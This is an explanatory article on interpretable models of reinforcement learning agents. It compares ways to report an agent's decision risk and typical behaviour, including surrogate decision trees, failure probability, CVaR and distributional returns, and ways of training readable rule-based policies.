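# Self-interpretable models that show a reinforcement learning agent's decision risk and typical behaviour

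## What it means for a model of an agent to explain itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks has produced agents that control robots and agents that play Go and video games at or above human level, but their decisions can be hard to follow. One remedy is to build a model of the agent from parts that a person can read, and to learn from those parts where the agent is likely to make mistakes and how it usually behaves.

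### Agents, policies and returns

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean a flat and return to its charging dock before its battery runs out. Its *state* at any moment is the information it has: its position, its battery charge, the minutes since it left the dock, and whether there is dirt ahead. Its *actions* are to move forward, to turn, or to head for the dock. The *reward* might be +1 for each patch of dirt it picks up and −50 if its battery runs out before it reaches the dock. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one outing.

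The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually given less weight. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 over three steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

Researchers model such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. The standard form, given in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The robot's route to the bedroom affects what happens next only if the state records it.

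The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. For the vacuum cleaner at 6% charge in the far bedroom, heading for the dock might be worth +2 and carrying on cleaning −30. Q-learning, a common training method, starts from rough guesses at these values and corrects them after every step. If action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the correction is

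$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest value.

An agent with a handful of states can store its values or policy in a table that anyone could look through. When the input is a camera image, the table would be too large, so a neural network has to approximate the values or the policy. The network passes the pixel values through layers of weighted sums to produce a score for each action. An engineer can print every weight, but no single weight stands for "the battery is low", and the choice depends on thousands or millions of them jointly. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that domain experts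 can't inspect such a policy or revise it where it is poor. When Delfosse and colleagues built agents that decide through readable concepts, such as objects and the relations between them, they found a previously unreported misalignment in the video game Pong and corrected it.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretability from explainability, two words that many researchers use interchangeably. It defines interpretability as a passive quality that a model has or lacks, and explainability as something people do to a model from outside, usually after training, with another method or a stand-in model. These outside explanations are *post hoc*. In a *self-interpretable* model, the model's own parts and calculations are the explanation. *TREX* (2026), which concerns agents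 with several objectives, makes the same distinction using the terms intrinsic and post hoc. Saulières makes it too, but reports no consensus on how to classify the field's methods.

A model can have the right form and still be unreadable. Glanois and colleagues call a model *simulatable* if a person can work through its calculation, and *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself. A decision tree sorts a state through a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an action. It meets both criteria when it is small and its questions concern familiar things like battery charge. A huge tree is not simulatable, but a neural network with only a few hidden nodes might be.

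The simplest way to get a readable policy is to train one. The designer chooses a form that people can follow, such as a small tree or a list of if–then rules, and searches within it for the policy with the highest return, so there is no network left to explain. According to Glanois and colleagues, this is difficult because the policy must both perform well and stay readable, and these goals conflict more as tasks grow. Most of the fully interpretable policies in their survey handled only toy problems.

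Many researchers therefore let a neural network solve the task first. They run this trained *teacher*, record the states it meets and the actions it takes, and fit a readable *student* to the record. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of states in which the student chooses the teacher's action. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it is the size of the difference between their actions. Among papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 34 that build such students, half of them decision trees. He counts another 54 that learn an understandable policy directly, though interpretability was not always the aim.

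A model can also keep most of the agent's network and make only its last stage readable. The earlier layers, the *encoder*, turn an observation into a list of numbers, and a new layer on top picks an action by comparing that list with stored examples, or *prototypes*. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a lightweight network to select the prototypes from the agent's own trajectories, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The readable layer then predicts actions with those prototypes held fixed. The paper reports that the agent performs as well as before. A person can follow the comparison ("this corner resembles that stored corner, where the robot turned left") but not why the encoder gives the two corners similar numbers.

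### Asking for risk and typical behaviour

Even with a readable policy, the owner of the vacuum cleaner is unlikely to check every decision in it. She would rather know in which situations the robot tends to go wrong and what it usually does.

In January 2024, Liu, Zhao and colleagues proposed a self-interpretable model in *BET* to provide "high-level explanations, such as decision risk and representative behaviors". The model was meant to estimate the risk of states and actions and to show how it reached a decision. The design, called the Backbone Extract Tree, treats a state as more error-prone the further it lies from a set of representative states. They tried it on a trained policy for a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two weaker units have to take turns absorbing damage from a stronger enemy. They identified four sub-strategies from the representative states: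 advance, surround the enemy, attack, and hit and run. The risky decisions clustered where the agent had to choose between the last two.

A saliency map, an older tool, is a heat map laid over the agent's input to mark the parts that most affect its choice. Liu and colleagues rejected saliency maps because gradient-based ones need access to the network's insides, which they assumed they did not have. They also objected that a gradient describes sensitivity at one state, while they wanted a picture of the whole state space. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had raised the more basic complaint that such a map shows where in an image the relevant information lies but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially alike.

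*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested saliency maps on game-playing agents by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the maps light up around a gap, or tunnel, in the wall. The bright patch did not reliably follow the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways, which is evidence against the popular reading that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

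Their test with Amidar, a game of avoiding enemies in a maze, is more relevant to risk. Nearby enemies seemed to look brighter on the maps, so a viewer might conclude that the agent recognises nearby danger. Atrey and colleagues measured the distances, then moved the enemies nearer and further away, and found almost no effect on saliency. They also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence, and found additional experimental support for only three in those papers. Practice has been slow to change. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most work with these maps as visual inspection of one agent in a few states, and identifies only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically.

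The other tool is an ordinary decision tree fitted to the agent's recorded choices. Standard algorithms choose each question so that more of the states in each resulting group share one action. Liu and colleagues object that a question chosen this way may mean nothing to a reader, and that this problem grows as the tree gets deeper. Ringer and Tokic (2026) find in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees copied from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably.

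Ringer and Tokic shrink the tree by cutting branches and rerunning the policy after each cut to measure how much reward is lost. On a simulated moon landing with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90% of the teacher's reward and one with 32 leaves earned 78%, although trees of around 120 leaves did worse than either and scores varied widely between runs. Size may therefore be easier to reduce than Liu and colleagues suggest, though Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better. But each leaf holds only an action, so unless someone adds the information, even a 32-leaf tree doesn't estimate how close a state is to a mistake or show how the agent spends its time.

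### When the student stands in for the teacher

Liu and colleagues call their tree self-interpretable, but they train it to imitate a network that somebody else has already trained. Other researchers would classify it differently. *ORCAID* (2026), which presents a way to turn continuous-action policies into rules, classes readable models that mimic an opaque policy as post hoc. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) calls a tree copied from an agent an interpretable *surrogate*.

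Both usages are defensible because they concern different questions. The student is fully transparent as a model in its own right, since anyone can trace how it gets from a state to an action. But it is a separate model from the teacher, so it can be wrong as an account of the teacher.

Rudin, writing mainly about criminal justice and medicine, argues that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Any surrogate that people need must therefore differ from the original somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and its user generally can't tell which cases those are.

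Even a high-fidelity model, which matches nearly all of another model's outputs, may not explain that model, because the two can rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. She prefers to call such fitted models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

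The vacuum cleaner can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it started every recorded outing with a full, healthy battery, so that charge always fell in step with the minutes since leaving the dock. The student's tree might contain the rule "return when charge falls below 20%", while the network responds to the minutes elapsed. The two agree in every recorded state. But if the robot is given an old battery that drains twice as fast, the tree predicts a safe return, and the robot runs out of power before it reaches the dock.

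This matters more for risk than for typical behaviour. A statement about what an agent usually does can still be true if a few cases are wrong. Errors in risky states are harder to notice because, according to Liu and colleagues, most of an agent's decisions are straightforward and only a minority are critical. Easy states therefore dominate any average, and a student could reach 95% fidelity while most of its disagreements with the agent fell in the states its reader cares about.

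Much of the difficulty disappears if the student replaces the teacher. Glanois and colleagues use this criterion to distinguish interpretable policies from post hoc ones. When the readable policy is the final controller, the network was only a means of training it and no longer needs explaining. The student's performance then matters more than how closely it imitates the network, whereas close imitation matters more if the network stays in control.

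Outperforming its teacher is a good reason to deploy a student, but it is also a sign that the student acts differently from the teacher somewhere that matters, which makes it a poorer guide to the teacher. On one version of the moon landing, Ringer and Tokic's student averaged a reward of 233 against its teacher's 149. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree likewise outperformed the network it was fitted to at Ms. Pac-Man.

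Replacing the network with the student lowers performance on harder tasks. Ringer and Tokic's student scored 5,023 on a simulated running robot, compared with the network's 8,898, and 1,815 on a walking robot, compared with 3,917. An operator who needs the higher performance will keep the network, and the student then becomes a surrogate again.

Deploying the student guarantees that its written rules choose the actions, but not that its risk estimates are correct. Whether the states those rules mark as dangerous really end badly depends on the environment. The student's own choices may also lead it into states that its teacher never visited and the records do not cover.

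## Choosing which risk the model should report

Suppose a model of the vacuum cleaner marks a spot in the hallway as risky. This could mean that the robot wavers there between two turns, that the recorded outings contain nothing like that spot, or that the robot usually runs out of battery soon after passing it. Researchers have used "risk" for all of these and for several other quantities. A state can score high on one and close to zero on another, so the designer has to choose a quantity before choosing a model.

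The available data limits which risks a model can report. For the Backbone Extract Tree, Liu and colleagues used only the states the agent met and the actions it took. A designer can work out from this record how settled the agent's choices are and how familiar a state is, but not how harmful a bad choice would be, because the record has no rewards and no list of failures.

### Wavering and unfamiliar states

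*Decision ambiguity* is how close a state lies to the boundary between two of the agent's actions. If the policy gives each action a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, one simple measure is

$$A(s) = 1 - \bigl(\pi(a_1\mid s) - \pi(a_2\mid s)\bigr),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two most probable actions. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an ambiguity of 1, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 0.03. Another common measure is the policy's *entropy*, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Some agents output an action without any probabilities. For those, the designer can use the student's probabilities, or measure the distance to the nearest recorded state in which the agent acted differently.

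*Unfamiliarity* is how far a state lies from all the data behind the model. If $D$ is the set of recorded states and $d$ a distance between states, it is

$$U(s) = \min_{x \in D} d(s,x).$$

The vacuum cleaner with the old battery might use 2% of its charge a minute, while every recorded outing used 1%. It would then be down to 20% after 40 minutes. The records contain many states with 20% charge and many at 40 minutes, but none with both. How unfamiliar the new state looks depends on $d$, because whoever defines $d$ must decide how many minutes count as much as 1% of charge.

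Liu and colleagues score a state by its distance from a set of representative states. This score mixes the two quantities, because a state can be far from every representative state either when it falls between two well-recorded groups or when the records contain nothing like it.

Neither quantity depends on what happens next. If two corridors of equal length lead to the dock and the robot takes each half the time, ambiguity is at its maximum of 1 even though there is no danger. The opposite case, in which ambiguity is low but the robot is in danger, is worse. Suppose a robot that learned in a flat without stairs moves to a house and drives off the top step every time it gets there. Ambiguity is near zero because the robot always makes the same choice, and after a few recorded falls the top step is also a familiar state.

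Liu and colleagues build on the hypothesis that an agent makes fewer errors where it acts consistently. This is plausible for errors that lowered the agent's reward often enough during training for it to unlearn them. But consistent behaviour does not rule out mistakes that never lowered its reward in training.

### The chance of reaching a bad state

To report danger directly, the designer has to write down which states count as bad, for example an empty battery away from the dock. *Failure probability* is then the chance of reaching one of them within a given number of steps. With $B$ for the set of bad states and $h$ for the number of steps,

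$$F_h^{\pi}(s) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\bigl(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le h \mid s_0 = s\bigr).$$

The step limit can greatly change the reported risk. A robot with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step has about a 10% chance of failing within 100 steps and a 63% chance within 1,000.

The policy matters as much. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, drop the step limit and distinguish the chance of failure under a given policy from the lowest and highest chances that any policy could produce. The lowest, with the step limit put back, is

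$$F_h^{\min}(s) = \min_{\pi} F_h^{\pi}(s).$$

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in the far bedroom with 12% charge. If it went straight back to its charger, it would have a 1% chance of running flat. With its usual behaviour, which is to finish the room first, the chance is 70%. An owner who wants a forecast needs the 70% figure, while the 1% figure is useful to someone who could take over, because it means a rescue is still possible.

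A *shield* blocks actions whose failure probability exceeds a set threshold, typically calculated by assuming that the agent will follow the safest policy afterwards. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard shield allows an action if the safest subsequent behaviour would avoid failure for $h$ steps with probability at least $1-\theta$. This assumption is optimistic, but the shield can also block later mistakes. Even so, Heck and colleagues show that judging each step separately can let the risk over a whole run exceed the target. The designer also has to choose the threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries both 1% and 0.1% for an agent that crosses slippery ground beside lava.

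Davoodi and Komeili (2021) use a yes-or-no version of the safest-policy measure in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*. They call a state risky if it is a catastrophic failure or if no known behaviour leads from it to safety. They grouped the recorded states of a simulated two-legged walker into about 150,000 nodes, of which about 900 were risky by this definition. A clumsy walker can be about to fall in a state not classed as risky, if some recorded run reached safety from a similar position.

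*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks to evaluate the agent's own policy, one estimating future reward and the other the future cost of safety violations. It prints both estimates on a graph of the agent's behaviour, so a reader can find states where both are high. The cost estimate gives later violations less weight, so it isn't quite a probability. For example, if a violation costs 1 and ends the run, a certain crash ten steps away has an estimated cost of only about 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.9, which a reader could mistake for a 35% chance of crashing.

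### How much depends on the choice

The *importance* of a choice is the gap between the best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

*From Actions to Words* (2025) explains that HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises an agent by showing clips of its most important states, ranks those states by this gap. When the vacuum cleaner was at 6% charge, heading for the dock was worth +2 and carrying on cleaning was worth −30, so the gap was 32.

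Other researchers use different gaps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-best value from the best. If the robot also has a slightly longer way to the dock, worth +1.5, this gap is only 0.5, and the state no longer looks important. Subtracting the average of the three values from the best gives about 10.8. The second-best gap suits an agent whose mistaken choices are almost as good as the best action, while the gap from the average is a better guide to the loss in value from a random malfunction.

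A state is important when the choice of action there matters, even if there is no danger. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies important states right beside the food in a version of Pac-Man, because moving away forgoes a reward. The choice of action can also stop mattering when the situation is at its worst. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) found states in Breakout where the ball was already out of reach and all 2,000 simulated continuations ended with the same return. If losing the ball counts as failure, failure is certain in those states whatever the agent does.

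Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, identify critical states by the average-value gap or, alternatively, by low policy entropy. They take a confident choice as a sign that much depends on it, whereas Liu and colleagues take consistent choices as a sign that the agent is less likely to err. Both can be right about the same state, since an agent may be confident at a red light both because stopping matters and because it has learned to stop. But the entropy measure requires an agent that is confident only where its choice matters, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs to act as randomly as it could without giving up too much return. An agent trained for return alone may be confident everywhere, which would make every state look critical.

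They also tested people's reactions to a set of critical states from Pong. Trust fell significantly when one of the states revealed a wrong action, but not when the set left out a state that should have been there. A viewer may therefore overlook a danger that the agent has failed to learn about.

Action values also come in the units of the reward, and an agent's own estimates of them can be wrong. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) instead define importance by experiment. They let the agent act at random for $n$ steps, return control to its policy, and measure how much return it loses on average compared with an undisturbed run. From this loss they derive a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to pass a chosen tolerance. A supervisor can understand this number without knowing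 how the game scores points.

Repeated simulation is too slow for live use, so Grushin and colleagues estimate the safety margin from a proxy, the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions. In the Atari game Beamrider, the lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses, which makes a fair case for using the margin to direct a supervisor's attention. However, the margin measures how harmful errors would be, not how likely this agent is to make them.

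### When the average hides the worst runs

Action values are averages, so they can hide a rare large loss. Suppose action A always returns 10, while action B returns 12 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. B has the higher mean, since $0.9 \times 12 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 10.3$. The gap in action values is only 0.3, which makes the choice look unimportant even though B returns −5 in its worst tenth of runs, 15 less than A.

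The model can report this difference as the *spread* of the return, usually its variance or standard deviation. A's standard deviation is 0 and B's is 5.1. However, unusually high returns increase the spread just as unusually low ones do. An action C that returns 8.6 with probability 0.9 and 25.6 with probability 0.1 has the same mean and standard deviation as B, but its worst outcome is 8.6.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, measures only the bad end. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) writes it as

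$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Z_u(s,a)\,du,$$

where $Z_u$ is the return at *quantile* $u$, the level that a share $u$ of runs does not exceed. For B, the worst tenth averages −5. The worst fifth is half −5 and half 12, so it averages 3.5. At $\alpha = 1$ the calculation covers all runs and gives the ordinary mean of 10.3. B's CVaR stays below A's until $\alpha$ reaches 0.85, so anyone who cares mainly about the worst half of runs should take A.

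Reporting a single quantile would be simpler, but its value can jump when probabilities change slightly. If the chance of B's bad outcome drops from 10% to 9.9%, the return at the 10% quantile rises from −5 to 12, while CVaR at 0.1 rises only from −5 to −4.83. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) addresses such jumps by averaging the quantiles just below the chosen one. It treats the chosen quantile as a readable way to state how cautious the agent should be.

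CVaR has limitations too. At 0.1 it ignores C's occasional 25.6, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent trained at one fixed risk level may miss rare successes. A designer who applies CVaR to costs has to use the upper end of the distribution, because high costs are the bad ones, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. CVaR also covers only harm that the reward reflects. If the vacuum cleaner loses no reward for knocking over a vase, the worst tenth of its returns can look excellent even if it breaks many vases. Failure probability would include this harm if the designer had listed a broken vase as a bad state.

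### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, so neither CVaR nor spread can come out of it. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates how likely each possible return is. Its central equation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, relates the random return $Z^{\pi}$ at one step to the random return at the next:

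$$Z^{\pi}(s,a) \overset{d}{=} r + \gamma\, Z^{\pi}(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses there. $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The return from the current state and action is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action, and all of these are random. The mean of $Z^{\pi}$ is the action value.

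Training resembles Q-learning. After each step, the program takes the distribution of returns it predicts for the next state, multiplies each return by the discount factor and adds the reward just received. If the next state's possible returns are −5 and 12, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the returns become −3.5 and 11.8. The program then shifts its prediction for the earlier state towards these values.

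The main methods differ in how they store the distribution. C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, uses a fixed grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. QR-DQN, from 2018, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With ten equally likely slots, it could store action B as one −5 and nine 12s. The mean of the slots is 10.3, and the lowest slot is the CVaR at 0.1. IQN, also from 2018, uses a network that takes any quantile level as input and outputs the return at that level.

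A plot of the stored distribution is easy to read but gives no reason for its shape. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, go further and trace the variance of the return to individual features of what the agent observes. They hide some features and split the resulting variance in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid o_C,a) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(Q^{\pi}(O,a)\mid o_C\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid O,a)\mid o_C\bigr].$$

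Here $G$ is the return, $O$ is the full observation and $o_C$ is the visible part of it. The first term on the right comes from the hidden features. The second term would remain even if the agent could see everything, for instance because its opponent plays at random.

In the vacuum cleaner example, the charge reading is hidden. Half the time the charge is high and carrying on returns 10. Otherwise it is low, and carrying on returns 10 or −10 with equal chance. The expected returns for high and low charge are 10 and 0, which have a variance of 25. The variance that remains once the charge is known is 0 or 100, which averages 50, so the total variance is 75. If the reading then appears and shows low charge, the variance rises from 75 to 100, so the reading has made the return less certain.

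With many features, the effect of revealing one depends on which others are already visible. Farhadyar and colleagues therefore average each feature's effect over every order in which they could reveal the features. This average is the feature's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing credit. On a tic-tac-toe board, the values form a coloured map showing which squares make the agent more or less certain of its return.

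The same network chooses the moves and supplies the predictions for partly hidden boards, so the explanation does not need a separate surrogate. Farhadyar and colleagues compared its Shapley values with exact ones, which can be calculated on small boards. In 4×4 Minesweeper, the rank correlation for the variance that remains under full observation was 0.82, compared with 0.64 for a surrogate network. The lowest correlation was 0.42, for the part of the variance due to hidden features in tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent. The method explains variance and not the lower tail, so it would treat actions B and C above alike. It also does not show whether a state is unfamiliar, because the variance can be low in a state unlike anything in training.

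All of these displays depend on predictions that the network learned partly from its own earlier predictions. *Value Flows* (2025) plotted predicted and real returns on a benchmark task and found that C51 produced a noisy distribution with several peaks, while another method's distribution collapsed to a single peak. Prasad's check was more closely tied to decisions, because it tested predicted differences in risk between two actions. In three small arcade games, repeated simulation refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest differences the networks predicted. In a simple corridor where the agent could see the size of each gamble, simulation confirmed 97% of the predictions. Distributional methods can therefore learn real risk, but a designer who reports CVaR from one needs to test it on the agent's own task.

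The choice among the measures comes down to who will use the report and what data the designer can get.

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision ambiguity | Is the agent close to choosing a different action? | States and actions, preferably with action probabilities | A developer looking for unsettled parts of a policy |
| Unfamiliarity | Do the records contain anything like this state? | Recorded states and a distance between them | Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model in a new setting |
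| Failure probability, agent's own policy | How likely is this agent to reach a bad state within $h$ steps? | A list of bad states, and runs of the agent or a model of its environment | An operator deciding whether to deploy the agent |
| Failure probability, safest policy | Could any behaviour still avoid a bad state? | A list of bad states and the probabilities of moving between states | The designer of a shield, or a person ready to take over |
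| Spread of the return | How much do results vary between runs? | Rewards from many runs, or a learned return distribution | A planner who needs predictable results |
| Lower tail of the return (CVaR) | How bad is the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs on average? | The same, with enough runs to include rare losses | An owner who can't afford an occasional large loss |
| Importance of the choice | How much return is at stake in this decision? | Action values, or a simulator that can replay the state | A supervisor who can watch only a few decisions |

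## Choosing how the structure is learned

A designer can train a readable model directly on the task or train it to imitate an agent that already works. Direct training requires an environment where the agent can fail thousands of times, while the simplest form of imitation requires only a log of what the working agent did.

### Training a readable policy directly

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, keep Q-learning but replace the network with lists of if–then rules, one list for each action. Each rule has a condition made of one or more thresholds, and a weight. The value of an action is the sum of the weights whose conditions hold:

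$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s),$$

where $\beta_{a,i}$ is the weight of rule $i$ for action $a$, and $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if its condition holds in state $s$ and 0 otherwise.

For the vacuum cleaner, the rules for heading to the dock might be +2 if charge is below 20% and +3 if it is below 10%. The rules for carrying on cleaning might be +4 if there is dirt ahead and −30 if charge is below 8%. At 6% charge with dirt ahead, heading for the dock is worth 5 and cleaning −26. The owner can calculate the gap of 31 directly from these values and see that the −30 rule accounts for 30 of those points.

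Finding good conditions is harder than finding good weights, because a threshold is either met or not and gives gradient training no slope to follow. Yang and colleagues therefore use *boosting*, which adds one rule at a time to reduce the remaining error. Their version, *orthogonal gradient boosting*, recalculates all the weights after each addition and scores a candidate condition $\phi$ by

$$\frac{|g_{\perp}^{\top}\phi|}{\lVert \phi_{\perp}\rVert}.$$

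Here $\phi$ is the list of the condition's 0s and 1s over the sampled states, and $g$ is the gradient of the prediction error in those states. The symbol $\perp$ means that the program has removed whatever the existing rules could reproduce with different weights. A candidate is therefore scored only on what it adds, which helps keep the number of rules small.

The agent learns from samples of its stored experience. It uses the first sample to build a list of $k$ rules for each action. On later samples, it repeatedly drops the rule with the smallest weight and searches for a better one, so the list never grows.

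Yang and colleagues tested ten rules per action on seven small classic environments. They compared the results with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and with A2C and PPO, which train a policy network. They state in their abstract that the rules match or exceed these methods. Against DQN, this is at least roughly true on six of the seven tasks. For example, in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the rules scored −147.7 and DQN −147.5. The exception is Taxi, where a taxi collects and delivers passengers. There the rules scored −21.5 and DQN 3.3, a gap that Yang and colleagues attribute to the fixed number of rules.

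The comparison also included ordinary Q-learning with a table, which did about as well as the rules or better on all seven tasks. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that rules can replace a network when a task is too large for a table. Adding more rules did not reliably improve performance. In Mountain Car, 10 rules per action gave the best reward, and 50 gave the highest success rate.

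Rules of this kind choose from a fixed menu of actions. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, store a few example states $s_i$, each with an action $a_i$. The policy's average action is a blend in which nearby examples count for more:

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(s)\,a_i}{1+\sum_i w_i(s)}, \qquad w_i(s) = c_i\, e^{-\tau \lVert s-s_i\rVert^2}.$$

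The learned number $c_i$ sets an example's overall influence, and the fixed number $\tau$ sets how quickly that influence fades with distance. If one example has weight 3 and a turn of 30 degrees, and another has weight 1 and a turn of 10 degrees, the robot turns $(3\times 30 + 1\times 10)/5 = 20$ degrees.

The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero. In a state far from every example, the examples' weights approach zero, so the action approaches the default. The examples' total share of the blend also approaches zero, so the reader can treat a low share as a warning that the state is unfamiliar.

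Akrour and colleagues use only states the agent has visited as examples, because gradient training could otherwise move the examples to states that make no sense to a person. Their program alternates between adjusting the actions and weights by gradient and swapping examples by random search, which favours examples that lie far apart. A neural network still estimates values during training, but the finished policy doesn't use it.

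The largest versions, with 20 or 40 examples, beat PPO on five of seven control tasks and the related method TRPO on two. The versions small enough to be easy to inspect did worse than both methods on every task. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with ten examples, though its state has 28 dimensions. A two-legged one learned to balance but never to walk, even with 40 examples.

A more recent method searches for whole programs. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies it to job shop scheduling, the problem of ordering jobs on machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Factories often use rules of thumb for this, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". The program chooses which of five such rules to apply at each moment. One program that the search found has the form "if this score is positive, use the most-work rule; else if that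 score is positive, use the fewest-operations rule; else use the shortest-operation rule". Each score is a weighted sum of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free.

The search makes random changes to the best program so far, tunes the weights of each variant, and keeps the variant with the highest return. It needs no teacher, and it works well when the reward arrives only once the schedule is complete, because it compares whole runs without estimating the value of any single step.

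Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of four because people struggle to follow large ones. A full program of that depth would still have 15 conditions, each with six numbers.

Hu and colleagues measured how much longer each schedule took than the best one known. On 16 groups of benchmark problems, the programs' average excess ranged from 1.0% to 16.2%. A PPO network choosing among the same five rules did worse on every group. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the excess was 1.0% for the programs and 7.1% for the network. Training took about 22 minutes for the programs and more than an hour for the network. The programs beat the network after just 100 practice runs, which took about 50 seconds. However, both methods were trained separately on each problem, so these figures don't show how a finished program would handle a new set of jobs.

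### Why small copying errors grow

Plain imitation fits the student once, to a record of the teacher's states and actions. This causes problems when the student runs by itself, because its own actions then decide which states it meets, and the record may not cover them.

Suppose the student chooses the teacher's action 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that a 200-step run contains no disagreement at all is

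$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

A 90% chance of a run without disagreement would require fidelity of about 99.95%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult states, so the true share of runs without disagreement can be well above 13%. Many disagreements are also harmless, such as going left instead of right around a chair.

More seriously, a disagreement can lead to further errors. If the student vacuum cleaner turns late at a doorway, it may end up in a corner behind the door where the teacher never went. The student is more likely to err again there because no recorded state resembles the corner, and the 99% figure covered only the states on the teacher's route.

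Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound for this. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the student's error rate in the states the teacher visits. Then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

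The bound contains $T^2$ because the student can make its first error at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of at most about $\varepsilon$ per step on average, and that error can raise the cost of up to $T$ steps. With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound allows an extra cost of 400. The worst possible run costs only 200, so the bound guarantees nothing at 99% fidelity.

Losses of this kind do occur in constructed cases. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which a student learns to predict each item from the correct previous one, but must use its own previous answer at test time. One mistake makes the following answers wrong too, until a second mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 76 expected mistakes in 200 steps, compared with two if mistakes did not carry over.

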